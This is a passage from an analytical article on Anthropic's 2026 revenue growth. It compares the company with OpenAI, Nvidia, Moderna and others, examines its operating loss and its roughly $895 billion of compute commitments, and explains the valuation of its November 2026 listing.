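### How accounting changes the lead

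Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is.

In September, several outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, a figure the company had given investors. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI had "grossed up" its usual figure of $50 billion to show what it would report under Anthropic's method. On that basis, annualised revenue at the end of September was about $70 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic.

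Applying the same ratio to the whole third quarter raises OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion and cuts Anthropic's lead from 70% to about 21%. Deducting platform fees from Anthropic's revenue instead leaves $15.6 billion against $10 billion, a lead of 56%. The first adjustment is probably fairer, because it treats both companies' partner sales the same way. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing investors the larger number, and the ratio may have been lower earlier in the quarter, when the company's business sales were smaller.

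The accounting has less effect on when Anthropic took the lead. Grossing up OpenAI's April run-rate by the same 40% gives $35 billion, so Anthropic would still have been behind that month. It would probably have moved ahead in May, when its run-rate passed $47 billion. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue, grossed up the same way, would be about $9.4 billion, still well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

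### Consumers and businesses

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, and has more than 100 million paying users. If all those users were consumers, they would each pay at most about $17 a month on average, a little less than a $20 plan.

On these figures, OpenAI's consumer revenue was about $5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $3.7 billion Anthropic earned from all its subscriptions, including seats bought by companies. Anthropic's lead comes from metered sales, which brought in about $13.2 billion. OpenAI's business revenue was about $5 billion, or perhaps $9 billion if the whole $4 billion accounting adjustment applies to business sales.

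Anthropic grew faster over the year partly because its customers who paid by usage could increase their spending by using Claude more, while OpenAI had to find more subscribers or sell them more expensive plans.

OpenAI has also been shifting toward business customers. 凤凰网 reports that its business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters. If so, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and provided three-quarters of OpenAI's growth, while consumer revenue rose by only about 19%. But those figures would make businesses only 37% of second-quarter revenue, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's finance chief told investors over the summer that most revenue came from business customers. OpenAI may define "business" in more than one way, or a smaller increase may have been rounded up to a doubling.

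### The two companies together

Some of Anthropic's growth came from taking business from OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) accounts for this by adding the two companies' revenue run-rates. The total roughly tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

Quarterly revenue gives a similar picture. Together the two companies had about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a little over five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's share of that total rose from about 26% to 63%, using the 2.6-fold figure for OpenAI. Its twelvefold growth is the product of the two changes:

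5.2 (growth of the combined total) × 2.4 (growth of Anthropic's share) ≈ 12.3

If Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue had stayed at its 2025 level, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $7 billion, still a fivefold increase. The share gain cannot continue for long, because Anthropic already has 63% of the combined revenue, and taking all of OpenAI's would multiply its own by only about 1.6.

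The third quarter also looks less weak when the two companies' figures are combined. Anthropic added less revenue than in the second quarter, but together the companies added about $8.7 billion, up from $7.8 billion. Their combined growth rate still fell, from about 75% to 48%.

### Google, Microsoft and Cursor

No other company that mainly develops AI models is close to these two. Each of the others, including Mistral in France and the Chinese laboratories, had a run-rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. They also cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was about 26% of that.

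The large cloud companies sell a lot of AI, but they also sell many other products. Google Cloud's revenue was $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up 48% from a year earlier and slightly more than Anthropic's three quarters later. That revenue includes sales of storage, ordinary computing and office software, as well as what Anthropic pays Google for compute.

Microsoft gives a separate figure for its AI business, but only as a run-rate. In January 2025 this was $13 billion, up 175% in a year. Anthropic's run-rate reached $14 billion in February 2026, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. At a similar size, Microsoft's AI business was growing quickly, but several times more slowly than Anthropic.

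Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX bought in August, grew about as fast as Anthropic had at a similar size. Its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in January 2025 to $1 billion that November. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $87 million in January 2024, according to VentureBeat, to about $1 billion a year later. OpenAI also grew more than tenfold on its way to $1 billion. Anthropic stands out because, after reaching $1 billion, it grew about ninefold in 2025 and was growing even faster in early 2026.

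### Established software companies

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion, close to the $1.2 billion of Palantir, a data analysis company. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, had $10.3 billion in its quarter to October 2025. SAP of Germany had €9.1 billion (about $10.6 billion) in the quarter to September. Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing, had $16.1 billion in its quarter to November.

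Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was far above the quarterly revenue of Salesforce or SAP in 2025. It was roughly equal to Oracle's, which would have been about $17 billion in the quarter to August 2026 if Oracle had kept growing at 14% a year. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue had been roughly equal to Palantir's.

None of the four companies grew nearly as fast as Anthropic. Salesforce grew 9% over the year, SAP 7%, Oracle 14% and Palantir 63%. The Next Web reports that Palantir's growth in the second quarter of 2026 was higher than OpenAI's 18%.

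The investor Tunguz says Anthropic took about three and a half years to reach $10 billion of annual revenue, while ServiceNow took 20, Palo Alto Networks 19 and Shopify 18. The figures for the other three companies appear to count from their founding. Counted that way, Anthropic took about five years, since it was founded in 2021 and its revenue over the previous twelve months passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

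VentureBeat similarly compares Salesforce's annual revenue with Anthropic's run-rate when it says that Salesforce took about 20 years to reach $30 billion and Anthropic "under three years". Anthropic's revenue over twelve months passed $30 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after it launched Claude. Correcting these comparisons makes Anthropic look slower, but it still grew several times faster than any of the other companies.

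### Growth at a similar size

Almost every company's growth slows as it gets larger, so comparing Anthropic with mature companies at their current size does not show how unusual its growth is. The table therefore also includes companies that were growing very quickly, and shows Google and Facebook both shortly before they went public and when they reached Anthropic's current size. All the figures except OpenAI's come from the companies' own results.

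| Company | Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 12.3 |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | 10 | 2.6 to 3 |
| Google Cloud | October–December 2025 | 17.7 | 1.5 |
| Oracle | September–November 2025 | 16.1 | 1.1 |
| SAP | July–September 2025 | about 10.6 | 1.1 |
| Salesforce | August–October 2025 | 10.3 | 1.1 |
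| Palantir | July–September 2025 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia | August–October 2023 | 18.1 | 3.1 |
| Moderna | October–December 2021 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| BioNTech | July–September 2021 | about 7.2 | 90 |
| Zoom | August–October 2020 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Facebook | April–June 2019 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Facebook | January–March 2012 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Google | October–December 2013 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Google | April–June 2004 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

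Nvidia, which makes the chips that train and run most AI models, is the closest comparison by size. Its quarterly revenue tripled to $18.1 billion as companies rushed to build data centres after the launch of ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, a multiple four times as high.

Nvidia, however, already had $5.9 billion of quarterly revenue a year earlier, more than four times what Anthropic started with. The increases in dollars are closer, at $12.2 billion for Nvidia and $15.6 billion for Anthropic. Nvidia's revenue has since grown by more than either amount, rising about $22 billion in a year to $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025.

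Moderna's growth multiple is the closest to Anthropic's. Its revenue rose from $571 million to $7.2 billion, almost all from one vaccine. Anthropic grew by nearly the same factor from a base more than twice as large, which is harder.

Growth at Google and Facebook had already slowed a great deal by the time they reached Anthropic's size. In the quarters shown, each had just under $17 billion of revenue, with growth of 17% at Google and 28% at Facebook. Google reached that size about nine years after listing and Facebook about seven, while Anthropic reached it before listing.

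### Testing the "fastest-growing" claims

The highest growth figure in circulation for Anthropic is 80-fold. Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown by this much in the first quarter "on an annualized basis" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but the article's headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, leaves out that qualification.

An annualised growth rate assumes that the quarter's growth repeats three more times. Anthropic's run-rate roughly tripled in the first quarter, which annualises to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or about 81-fold. Its recognised revenue rose by a factor of 2.32, which annualises to about 29-fold. The 80-fold figure therefore reflects a real burst of growth, but first-quarter revenue was only 12.6 times as high as a year earlier.

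In April, Axios looked for a company "in any industry, in any era" that had grown its own sales so quickly at that scale, and found none. Anthropic had just announced a revenue run-rate of $30 billion, and its latest quarterly revenue was $4.7 billion.

The vaccine makers' growth contradicts that claim as it stood in April. Moderna's revenue in the second quarter of 2021 was $4.4 billion, about 65 times as much as a year earlier. Its fourth-quarter revenue that year annualises to $29 billion, about the same as Anthropic's run-rate. BioNTech's revenue grew about 39-fold over the whole of 2021, to €19 billion. Most of that revenue was its share of profits on the vaccine it developed with Pfizer, so it is not quite comparable with ordinary sales.

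Axios excludes companies that grew through government contracts, and governments bought most of these vaccines. The exclusion is reasonable for studying how customers behave in an ordinary market, but it makes the claim much narrower than "any industry, in any era".

The claim became stronger as Anthropic grew. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, 14.7 times that of a year earlier, and $17 billion in the third, 12.3 times that of a year earlier. Neither vaccine maker reached half of the third-quarter figure while growing that quickly. It is therefore defensible to say that no known company has reached quarterly revenue above $10 billion after growing twelvefold in a year without buying other companies.

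You and Bye claim more cautiously that growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic at least roughly matches the fastest on record for businesses this large. Grouping the two companies makes OpenAI's growth look more exceptional than it is, since Nvidia tripled its revenue at a larger size than OpenAI has reached.

Sustained growth of this kind has been rare among ordinary companies. Morgan Stanley (2026) compared OpenAI's forecasts with nearly 18,900 five-year growth records from 1950 to 2024, all for US public companies that began with $2 billion to $5 billion in annual sales. It found the forecasts highly improbable, though not impossible. Most of the companies with the fastest sales growth on record grew through mergers, which makes Anthropic's growth even more unusual.

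Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion puts it in the same size group. If its fourth-quarter revenue is $20 billion, its 2026 total will be about $53 billion. Even if annual revenue then stayed flat until 2030, growth would average about 63% a year over the five years. A steep fall in revenue would quickly lower that average, so a five-year record is a stricter test than a single year.

The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* cites Epoch AI's finding that only seven US companies had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion of annual revenue within ten years. It lists Tesla and Meta as the fastest, at seven years, and Google at ten. Nvidia's accounts suggest it was slightly quicker than Tesla and Meta, growing from $11.7 billion in the year to January 2019 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025.

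Anthropic passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If its run-rate rose about 23% from October's $81 billion and stayed there for a year, its annual revenue would reach $100 billion. It could break the record by several years. But Epoch AI also found that many companies that quickly reached $10 billion, including Moderna, had yet to pass $40 billion.

### What the precedents suggest about durability

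The fastest-growing companies in the table fared very differently afterwards. Moderna's annual revenue rose slightly to $19.3 billion in 2022, then fell to $6.8 billion in 2023 and $3.2 billion in 2024. Zoom, whose video calls replaced office meetings during the pandemic, kept most of its new sales, but its revenue growth slowed from 55% in the year to January 2022 to 7% in the next. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled again in the two years after October 2023.

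The reason for the demand seems to explain much of this. The pandemic created a sudden need for what Moderna and Zoom sold, and that need shrank as the emergency ended. No equivalent event is behind Anthropic's growth, and companies will still need software written next year, so a collapse like Moderna's is less likely. But Nvidia is weaker evidence for continued growth than it looks, because it depends on the same demand for AI. If businesses decided that AI agents were not worth the money, both Nvidia and Anthropic would suffer.

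Contracts give less protection against a fall in revenue than investors might hope. When Moderna reported its 2021 results, it had signed agreements for about $19 billion of vaccine deliveries in 2022, which covered almost all of that year's revenue, but its revenue fell in 2023. Anthropic has less certainty about the coming year than Moderna had, because its $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue is less than its revenue in the third quarter alone. But Google and Facebook grew for many years without long contracts, because advertisers kept finding that the advertisements paid for themselves.

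Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, whereas Nvidia, Moderna and Zoom were clearly profitable during their fastest growth. Nvidia had operating income of $10.4 billion on revenue of $18.1 billion in the quarter ending in October 2023. A company that keeps more than half its revenue as profit can cut prices to defend its sales and still make money, but Anthropic has much less room to do so.

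Anthropic also has to replace its products unusually quickly. Models released in the six months to 30 September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Moderna's vaccine and Google's search engine each supported several years of sales, although Google improved its product constantly. Anthropic's customers seem willing to pay for each new model, but the company could lose sales within months if a competitor released better models.

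OpenAI may be the most useful precedent, since it sold a similar product. You and Bye note that OpenAI had $28 million of revenue in 2022, then grew more than tenfold to a $1 billion run-rate in 2023 after launching ChatGPT. Growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. They suggest that coding agents may have given Anthropic a similar burst of growth when the agents became good enough for serious work in late 2025, around the release of Opus 4.5.

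If Anthropic followed the same pattern and tripled its quarterly revenue over the next year, it would have revenue of about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2027 and $141 billion over those four quarters. Cape Fear Advisors estimates about $82 billion for the coming year if the third-quarter slowdown continues, and at least $193 billion under every growth rate it measured from the October filing.

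You and Bye think future growth depends partly on whether better models keep opening up new kinds of work. If they do, each advance could start another period of rapid adoption, as ChatGPT and coding agents did. If most of the growth comes from companies adopting tools that already exist, it should slow once those companies have them. Twelvefold annual growth must end soon either way, because three more years of it would bring Anthropic's annual sales to roughly the size of the world economy.

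## What did it cost to earn the revenue?

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its $17.0 billion of revenue, which left an operating loss of $567 million. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million. Compute was the largest cost, at $9.9 billion. The business still brought in more cash than it used, mainly because some of the largest expenses were not paid in cash. But Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and will need much more revenue to pay for it.

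### From revenue to operating loss

Expenses rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The table shows where the money went. Sacra gives the third-quarter compute cost, and Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $17 billion") gives adjusted operating income for both quarters. The second-quarter compute cost comes from a ratio that Tully reports, and the other rows follow by subtraction.

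| $ million | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | +5,401 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 5,560 | 9,863 | about +4,300 |
| Other costs in the adjusted measure | about 3,760 | about 4,630 | about +870 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | 2,235 | 2,463 | +228 |
| Costs the adjusted measure leaves out | 1,261 | 3,030 | +1,769 |
| **Operating income or loss** | 974 | −567 | −1,541 |

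The "other costs" include cash salaries, marketing and the fees that cloud platforms keep. The split assumes that the compute line contains no share-based pay.

Rijo reports that Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Anthropic is presumably giving shares, since the charges are non-cash.

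Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. If it had kept its second-quarter adjusted margin, it would have made about $250 million even after those charges.

### Short-term compute

Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher. To have enough for the third quarter of 2026, it would have had to order it between January and September 2025, when its revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion a quarter. Few companies would have ordered enough to support $17 billion. Demand exceeded Anthropic's plans, so it had to rent the rest at short notice for a higher price.

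The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term capacity Anthropic used to run its business, and about half of the quarter's compute cost. Deutscher calls it a "charge", which could wrongly suggest a one-off penalty. The extra cost is only the difference between the $5.0 billion and what the same capacity would have cost under a long contract. Anthropic does not publish this difference.

Adjusted operating income fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third. A fairly small premium on short-term compute would have been enough to cause this drop. Keeping the margin at the second-quarter level would have required about $820 million more profit. If short-term compute cost 20% more than long-term compute, Anthropic would have saved that much by buying all its short-term compute at the long-term price. The $600 million of price reductions also lowered the margin. Adding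 that amount back to both revenue and profit raises the third-quarter margin to about 17%.

Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Margins should then improve, unless demand again exceeds what Anthropic planned for. If demand falls short instead, Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it booked far ahead and doesn't need.

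### What adjusted operating income leaves out

Excluding $1.07 billion of share-based pay and $1.96 billion of charitable charges turns the $567 million loss into an adjusted profit of $2.463 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) reports an operating margin of 15% with the adjustment and minus 3% under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules.

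Companies defend such adjustments on the grounds that the charges use no cash and can vary a lot from quarter to quarter. This argument is reasonable for the donation charges, which depend on how much employees choose to give, but much weaker for share-based pay. Anthropic's staff work partly in return for shares and would presumably want higher salaries without them. Existing shareholders bear the cost, since each new share reduces their portion of the company and its future profits.

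In *Bei Anthropic und Co. wird der Gewinn zur Definitionsfrage* (roughly, "At Anthropic and others, profit becomes a matter of definition"), Koch (2026) argues that share-based pay, paper gains and special items increasingly distort the results of large technology companies, and treats Anthropic as a drastic case.

Anthropic's operating profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, counting share-based pay as a cost but leaving out the donations. This is probably the fairest single measure of the quarter, but share-based pay is likely to rise. At the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of expense still to record for restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive over time. Spread evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, that would be about $2 billion a quarter. At the third quarter's revenue, it would take about 12 percentage points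 off the 15% adjusted margin.

Early reports gave a lower adjusted margin. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives an October figure of 11% on preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion, which implies an adjusted profit of about $1.85 billion. The filed profit was about $600 million higher, but filed revenue was only about $160 million higher, so most of the difference must have come from lower costs or from a change in which costs Anthropic counted.

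### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives a ratio of 0.69 in one place and 67 cents of sales per dollar in another. Both figures mean that Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure than it earned in revenue. The ratio rose to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 1.72 in the third.

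| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 2.0 | about 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | about 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | about 3.4 | about 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | about 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

The figure for the third quarter of 2025 follows from Caijing's report that compute costs rose 382% in a year. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total of $18.8 billion minus the figures for the other two quarters.

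The year's growth can therefore be split into two parts:

4.8 (growth of compute spending) × 2.5 (growth of revenue per dollar of compute) ≈ 12.3

If Anthropic had earned the same revenue per dollar of compute as a year earlier, its compute spending would have brought in about $6.7 billion instead of $17 billion. The improvement probably came from more efficient models and from using a larger share of its compute to serve paying customers, but revenue per dollar of compute doesn't show how much each contributed.

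A ratio of 1.72 means that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, leaving 42 cents. This is not a gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of providing what customers bought. Anthropic's compute cost also covers training new models, research and its own staff's use of Claude. If Anthropic doubled its training runs, the ratio would fall even if every sale were as profitable as before.

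Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that the 80% margin quoted for Anthropic leaves out the cost of training. If that margin still held in the third quarter, serving customers cost at most about $3.4 billion, and at least $6.5 billion of the compute bill went to training and other work.

An 80% margin would mean that each extra sale is very profitable once a model exists. But Anthropic can hardly stop training new models when more than 80% of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. The compute ratio is therefore a better guide than the margin to whether the whole business can cover its costs, though the margin is more useful for judging what one more customer is worth.

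### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss, which includes financing items and tax as well as operating costs, was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. EconoTimes reports that $21.9 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into shares now worth $100. If the shares triple in value, the note is worth $300. The company then records a $200 loss because the note it owes is worth more, although it has paid out no extra money. When the note converts, the investor receives shares and the company no longer owes the debt.

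Anthropic's net losses therefore grew as investors valued the company more highly, and a fall in its value would have produced a paper gain. The growth in losses had little to do with sales. In the second quarter, Anthropic's operating income beat a $559 million forecast that The Wall Street Journal had reported in May, yet the company had a net loss of $66.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*). AP reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was accounting charges from the company's rising value.

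Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice and gives the loss little weight. That describes the business correctly, but the notes did cost the other shareholders, who now own a smaller share of the company.

### Cash and commitments

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. About $2.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, despite the operating loss, because share-based pay and the donation charges used no cash. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half because it mostly rented its computers. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line.

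The commitments are much larger. Anthropic had agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, including some it signed after September. EconoTimes breaks down the total by when the money falls due:

| Period | Committed payments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about 378 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 448 | 30 |

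The first two rows add up to the $447.5 billion due before 2031. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on compute, and the payments due in the next twelve months are nearly 80% higher. Average annual payments then rise to about three times the third-quarter rate through 2030. The average after 2030 is low probably because contracts end, not because Anthropic plans to use less compute.

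Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and Deutscher reports that deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. Some of these companies are also Anthropic's customers or investors. Anthropic is also starting to buy more of its own equipment. Its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion to about $314 billion in the nine months to the third quarter. Tully describes a "hybrid" approach in which Anthropic buys chips for dedicated data centres that other companies operate. This could lower the cost per unit of compute but requires more money upfront.

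Anthropic could avoid some of the $895.4 billion, because about $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that Anthropic or its partners can still end, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic updates its prospectus") lists partners' financing, finished facilities and regulatory approval among these conditions. Some partners depend on outside lenders, so tighter credit could delay Anthropic's capacity or make it more expensive.

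Other contracts are much harder to get out of. Some have take-or-pay terms, which require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. The $630 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. Anthropic's customers have promised it only $13.8 billion.

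### How much revenue would carry the commitments?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the revenue Anthropic needs. It assumes that the committed payments are its whole compute cost, that it pays them evenly within each period, and that its other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue, as in the third quarter. It ignores share-based pay, interest and tax. Each dollar of revenue then leaves 73 cents for compute, so:

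Revenue needed to break even = committed payments ÷ 0.73

| Period | Revenue needed to break even ($ billion a year) | Revenue needed for a 15% margin ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 96 | 120 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 159 | 200 |

Anthropic's run-rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. To break even, it would need average revenue about 18% above that pace over the first twelve months and about twice that pace over the following three years. Doubling is small next to its recent twelvefold growth, but Tully points out that Anthropic's payments are largely fixed, whatever its sales turn out to be. EconoTimes reports that Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said before the listing that Anthropic must grow substantially to meet its commitments, which this calculation supports.

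If revenue instead stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would fall about $11 billion short in the first twelve months, which it could easily cover. The shortfall would then grow to about $57 billion a year, and the $146.6 billion of liquidity would run out in early 2030. Money from the November share sale and new borrowing would delay that, though lenders would probably be less generous to a company that had stopped growing.

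The break-even revenue for late 2027 to 2030 depends heavily on the assumptions. It would drop from $159 billion a year to about $121 billion if all the arrangements with conditions or termination rights fell away, and their payments were spread over time like the rest. It would also fall if salaries and marketing grew more slowly than sales. It would rise if Anthropic again had to buy short-term compute on top of what it has already promised to pay for.

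## How did investors value the growth before and after the listing?

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or about 19 times its run-rate revenue, when it priced its first public shares on 18 November 2026. That multiple was only slightly lower than in May, when revenue was growing much faster. Press reports had suggested a valuation of as much as $2 trillion. In their first two weeks of trading, the shares ranged from $73.85 to $123.18.

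### Expectations before the listing

Private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. By August, some of its backers expected an October listing to value it at $2 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune. That would have exceeded the $1.77 trillion at which SpaceX had listed in June. Evalueserve's *Anthropic and the Mega-IPO March Set to Rewire Capital Flows* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic might raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

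These hopes date from the end of Anthropic's fastest growth. Its annual revenue run-rate had just passed $65 billion, so a $2 trillion valuation was about 31 times that. In mid-October, preliminary third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion showed that growth had slowed sharply in August and September. Later that month, Anthropic's bankers reportedly valued it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Etzioni, 2026, *Etzioni on AI*).

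Nasdaq Private Market, which helps employees and early investors sell shares in unlisted companies, valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion in late October, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) (roughly, "Is a 'kindergartner' aiming for a trillion in revenue?"). This was 45% above May's valuation but 30% below the $2 trillion reported in the press. Private share sales are infrequent, so their prices are only a rough guide, and we can't tell from one valuation two weeks after the revenue report how much the report affected prices. Small investors seemed untroubled, and sentiment about Anthropic was "extremely bullish" on Stocktwits, a message board for share traders.

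The listing valuation depended on forecast revenue of $190-200 billion in 2028, still two years away, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Outlook Business explains that investors often price fast-growing software companies without steady profits as a multiple of revenue, but that looking two years ahead is less typical. However, backers of the AI chip maker Cerebras also cited 2028 revenue before its listing this year, and SpaceX's projections ran to 2029.

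Anthropic's valuation looks more modest when compared with revenue forecast for 2028. At $195 billion of revenue that year, a $2 trillion valuation would be about 10 times sales and a $1.5 trillion valuation about 8 times. Assuming revenue of $53 billion in 2026, Anthropic would have to grow by about 92% a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach that figure. That is far slower than its recent growth, but few companies of this size have grown that fast.

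### The November market fall

Anthropic published its full third-quarter figures on 2 November, including the operating loss of $567 million. Three days later, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

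Anthropic's slowdown may have added to the second worry, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this. The press had reported revenue of $16.8 billion weeks earlier, so investors learned little about sales from the 2 November filing. The operating loss and the larger compute commitments were newer information.

The fall mattered to Anthropic because investors compare a new share with those they can already buy, so if established AI companies become 12% cheaper, they will expect a newcomer to be cheaper too. A 12% cut would have taken a $2 trillion valuation to about $1.76 trillion. That explains only about half of the drop to the eventual $1.5 trillion, although AI shares may have fallen further than the index.

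Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that investors were nervous about a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress, public hostility to AI and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. Several technology companies had recently dropped plans to list, but Anthropic went ahead.

### From $70 to $83 a share

Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company then raised both the number and the price. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million shares at $83 each. It also gave the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, an option to buy 147 million more.

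| | First plan | Priced on 18 November | Closed on 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the offer | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Amount raised | $58 billion to $64 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Value of the company, fully diluted | about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion | about $1.51 trillion | about $1.52 trillion |

The values in the last row are the share price multiplied by about 18.2 billion shares, or 18.4 billion after the banks used their option. Both counts add the new shares Anthropic sold to the 16.94 billion shares given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026).

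Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and existing shareholders who sold some of their holdings received the rest, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The company also sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares privately, at the same $83, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. This brought the total to $119.5 billion.

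Before the listing, Singh (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic was seeking up to $90.4 billion. That figure probably includes the private sale. Selling 825 million shares at $78 would have raised only $64.4 billion, but adding the $26.0 billion from the private sale brings the total to almost exactly $90.4 billion.

### Above the range but below expectations

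Before a listing, the underwriters publish a price range and ask investment funds how many shares they would buy at different prices. They then set one price for everybody. If orders far exceed the shares on offer, they can raise the price above the range, sell more shares, or do both, as they did here.

The range is therefore a starting point, and banks often set it cautiously because a company looks unwanted if it has to price below the range and popular if it prices above it. Buyers also want a chance of a quick gain in return for the risk of buying an untested share.

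Anthropic set its price range in November, after growth had slowed and the market had fallen. The top of the range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, the same as its private-market value in late October. The final price was 6% higher, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the bankers' reported range in October. A $2 trillion valuation would have required a price of about $110 a share. Demand was stronger than the banks had assumed in November, but not necessarily as strong as had been hoped in August.

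Anthropic still raised more money than the press had expected. At a $2 trillion valuation, raising $100 billion would have meant selling new shares equal to 5% of the company. Anthropic instead raised $117.6 billion from the public and private sales combined, in exchange for about 7.7% of the company. Existing shareholders were left with a smaller share of a company valued at less than $2 trillion, but the company had more cash to cover its compute commitments.

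### Why the reported values differ

On 18 November, news reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A day later the shares had risen 17%, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value of $1.3 trillion. Both valuations are reasonable because they count different shares.

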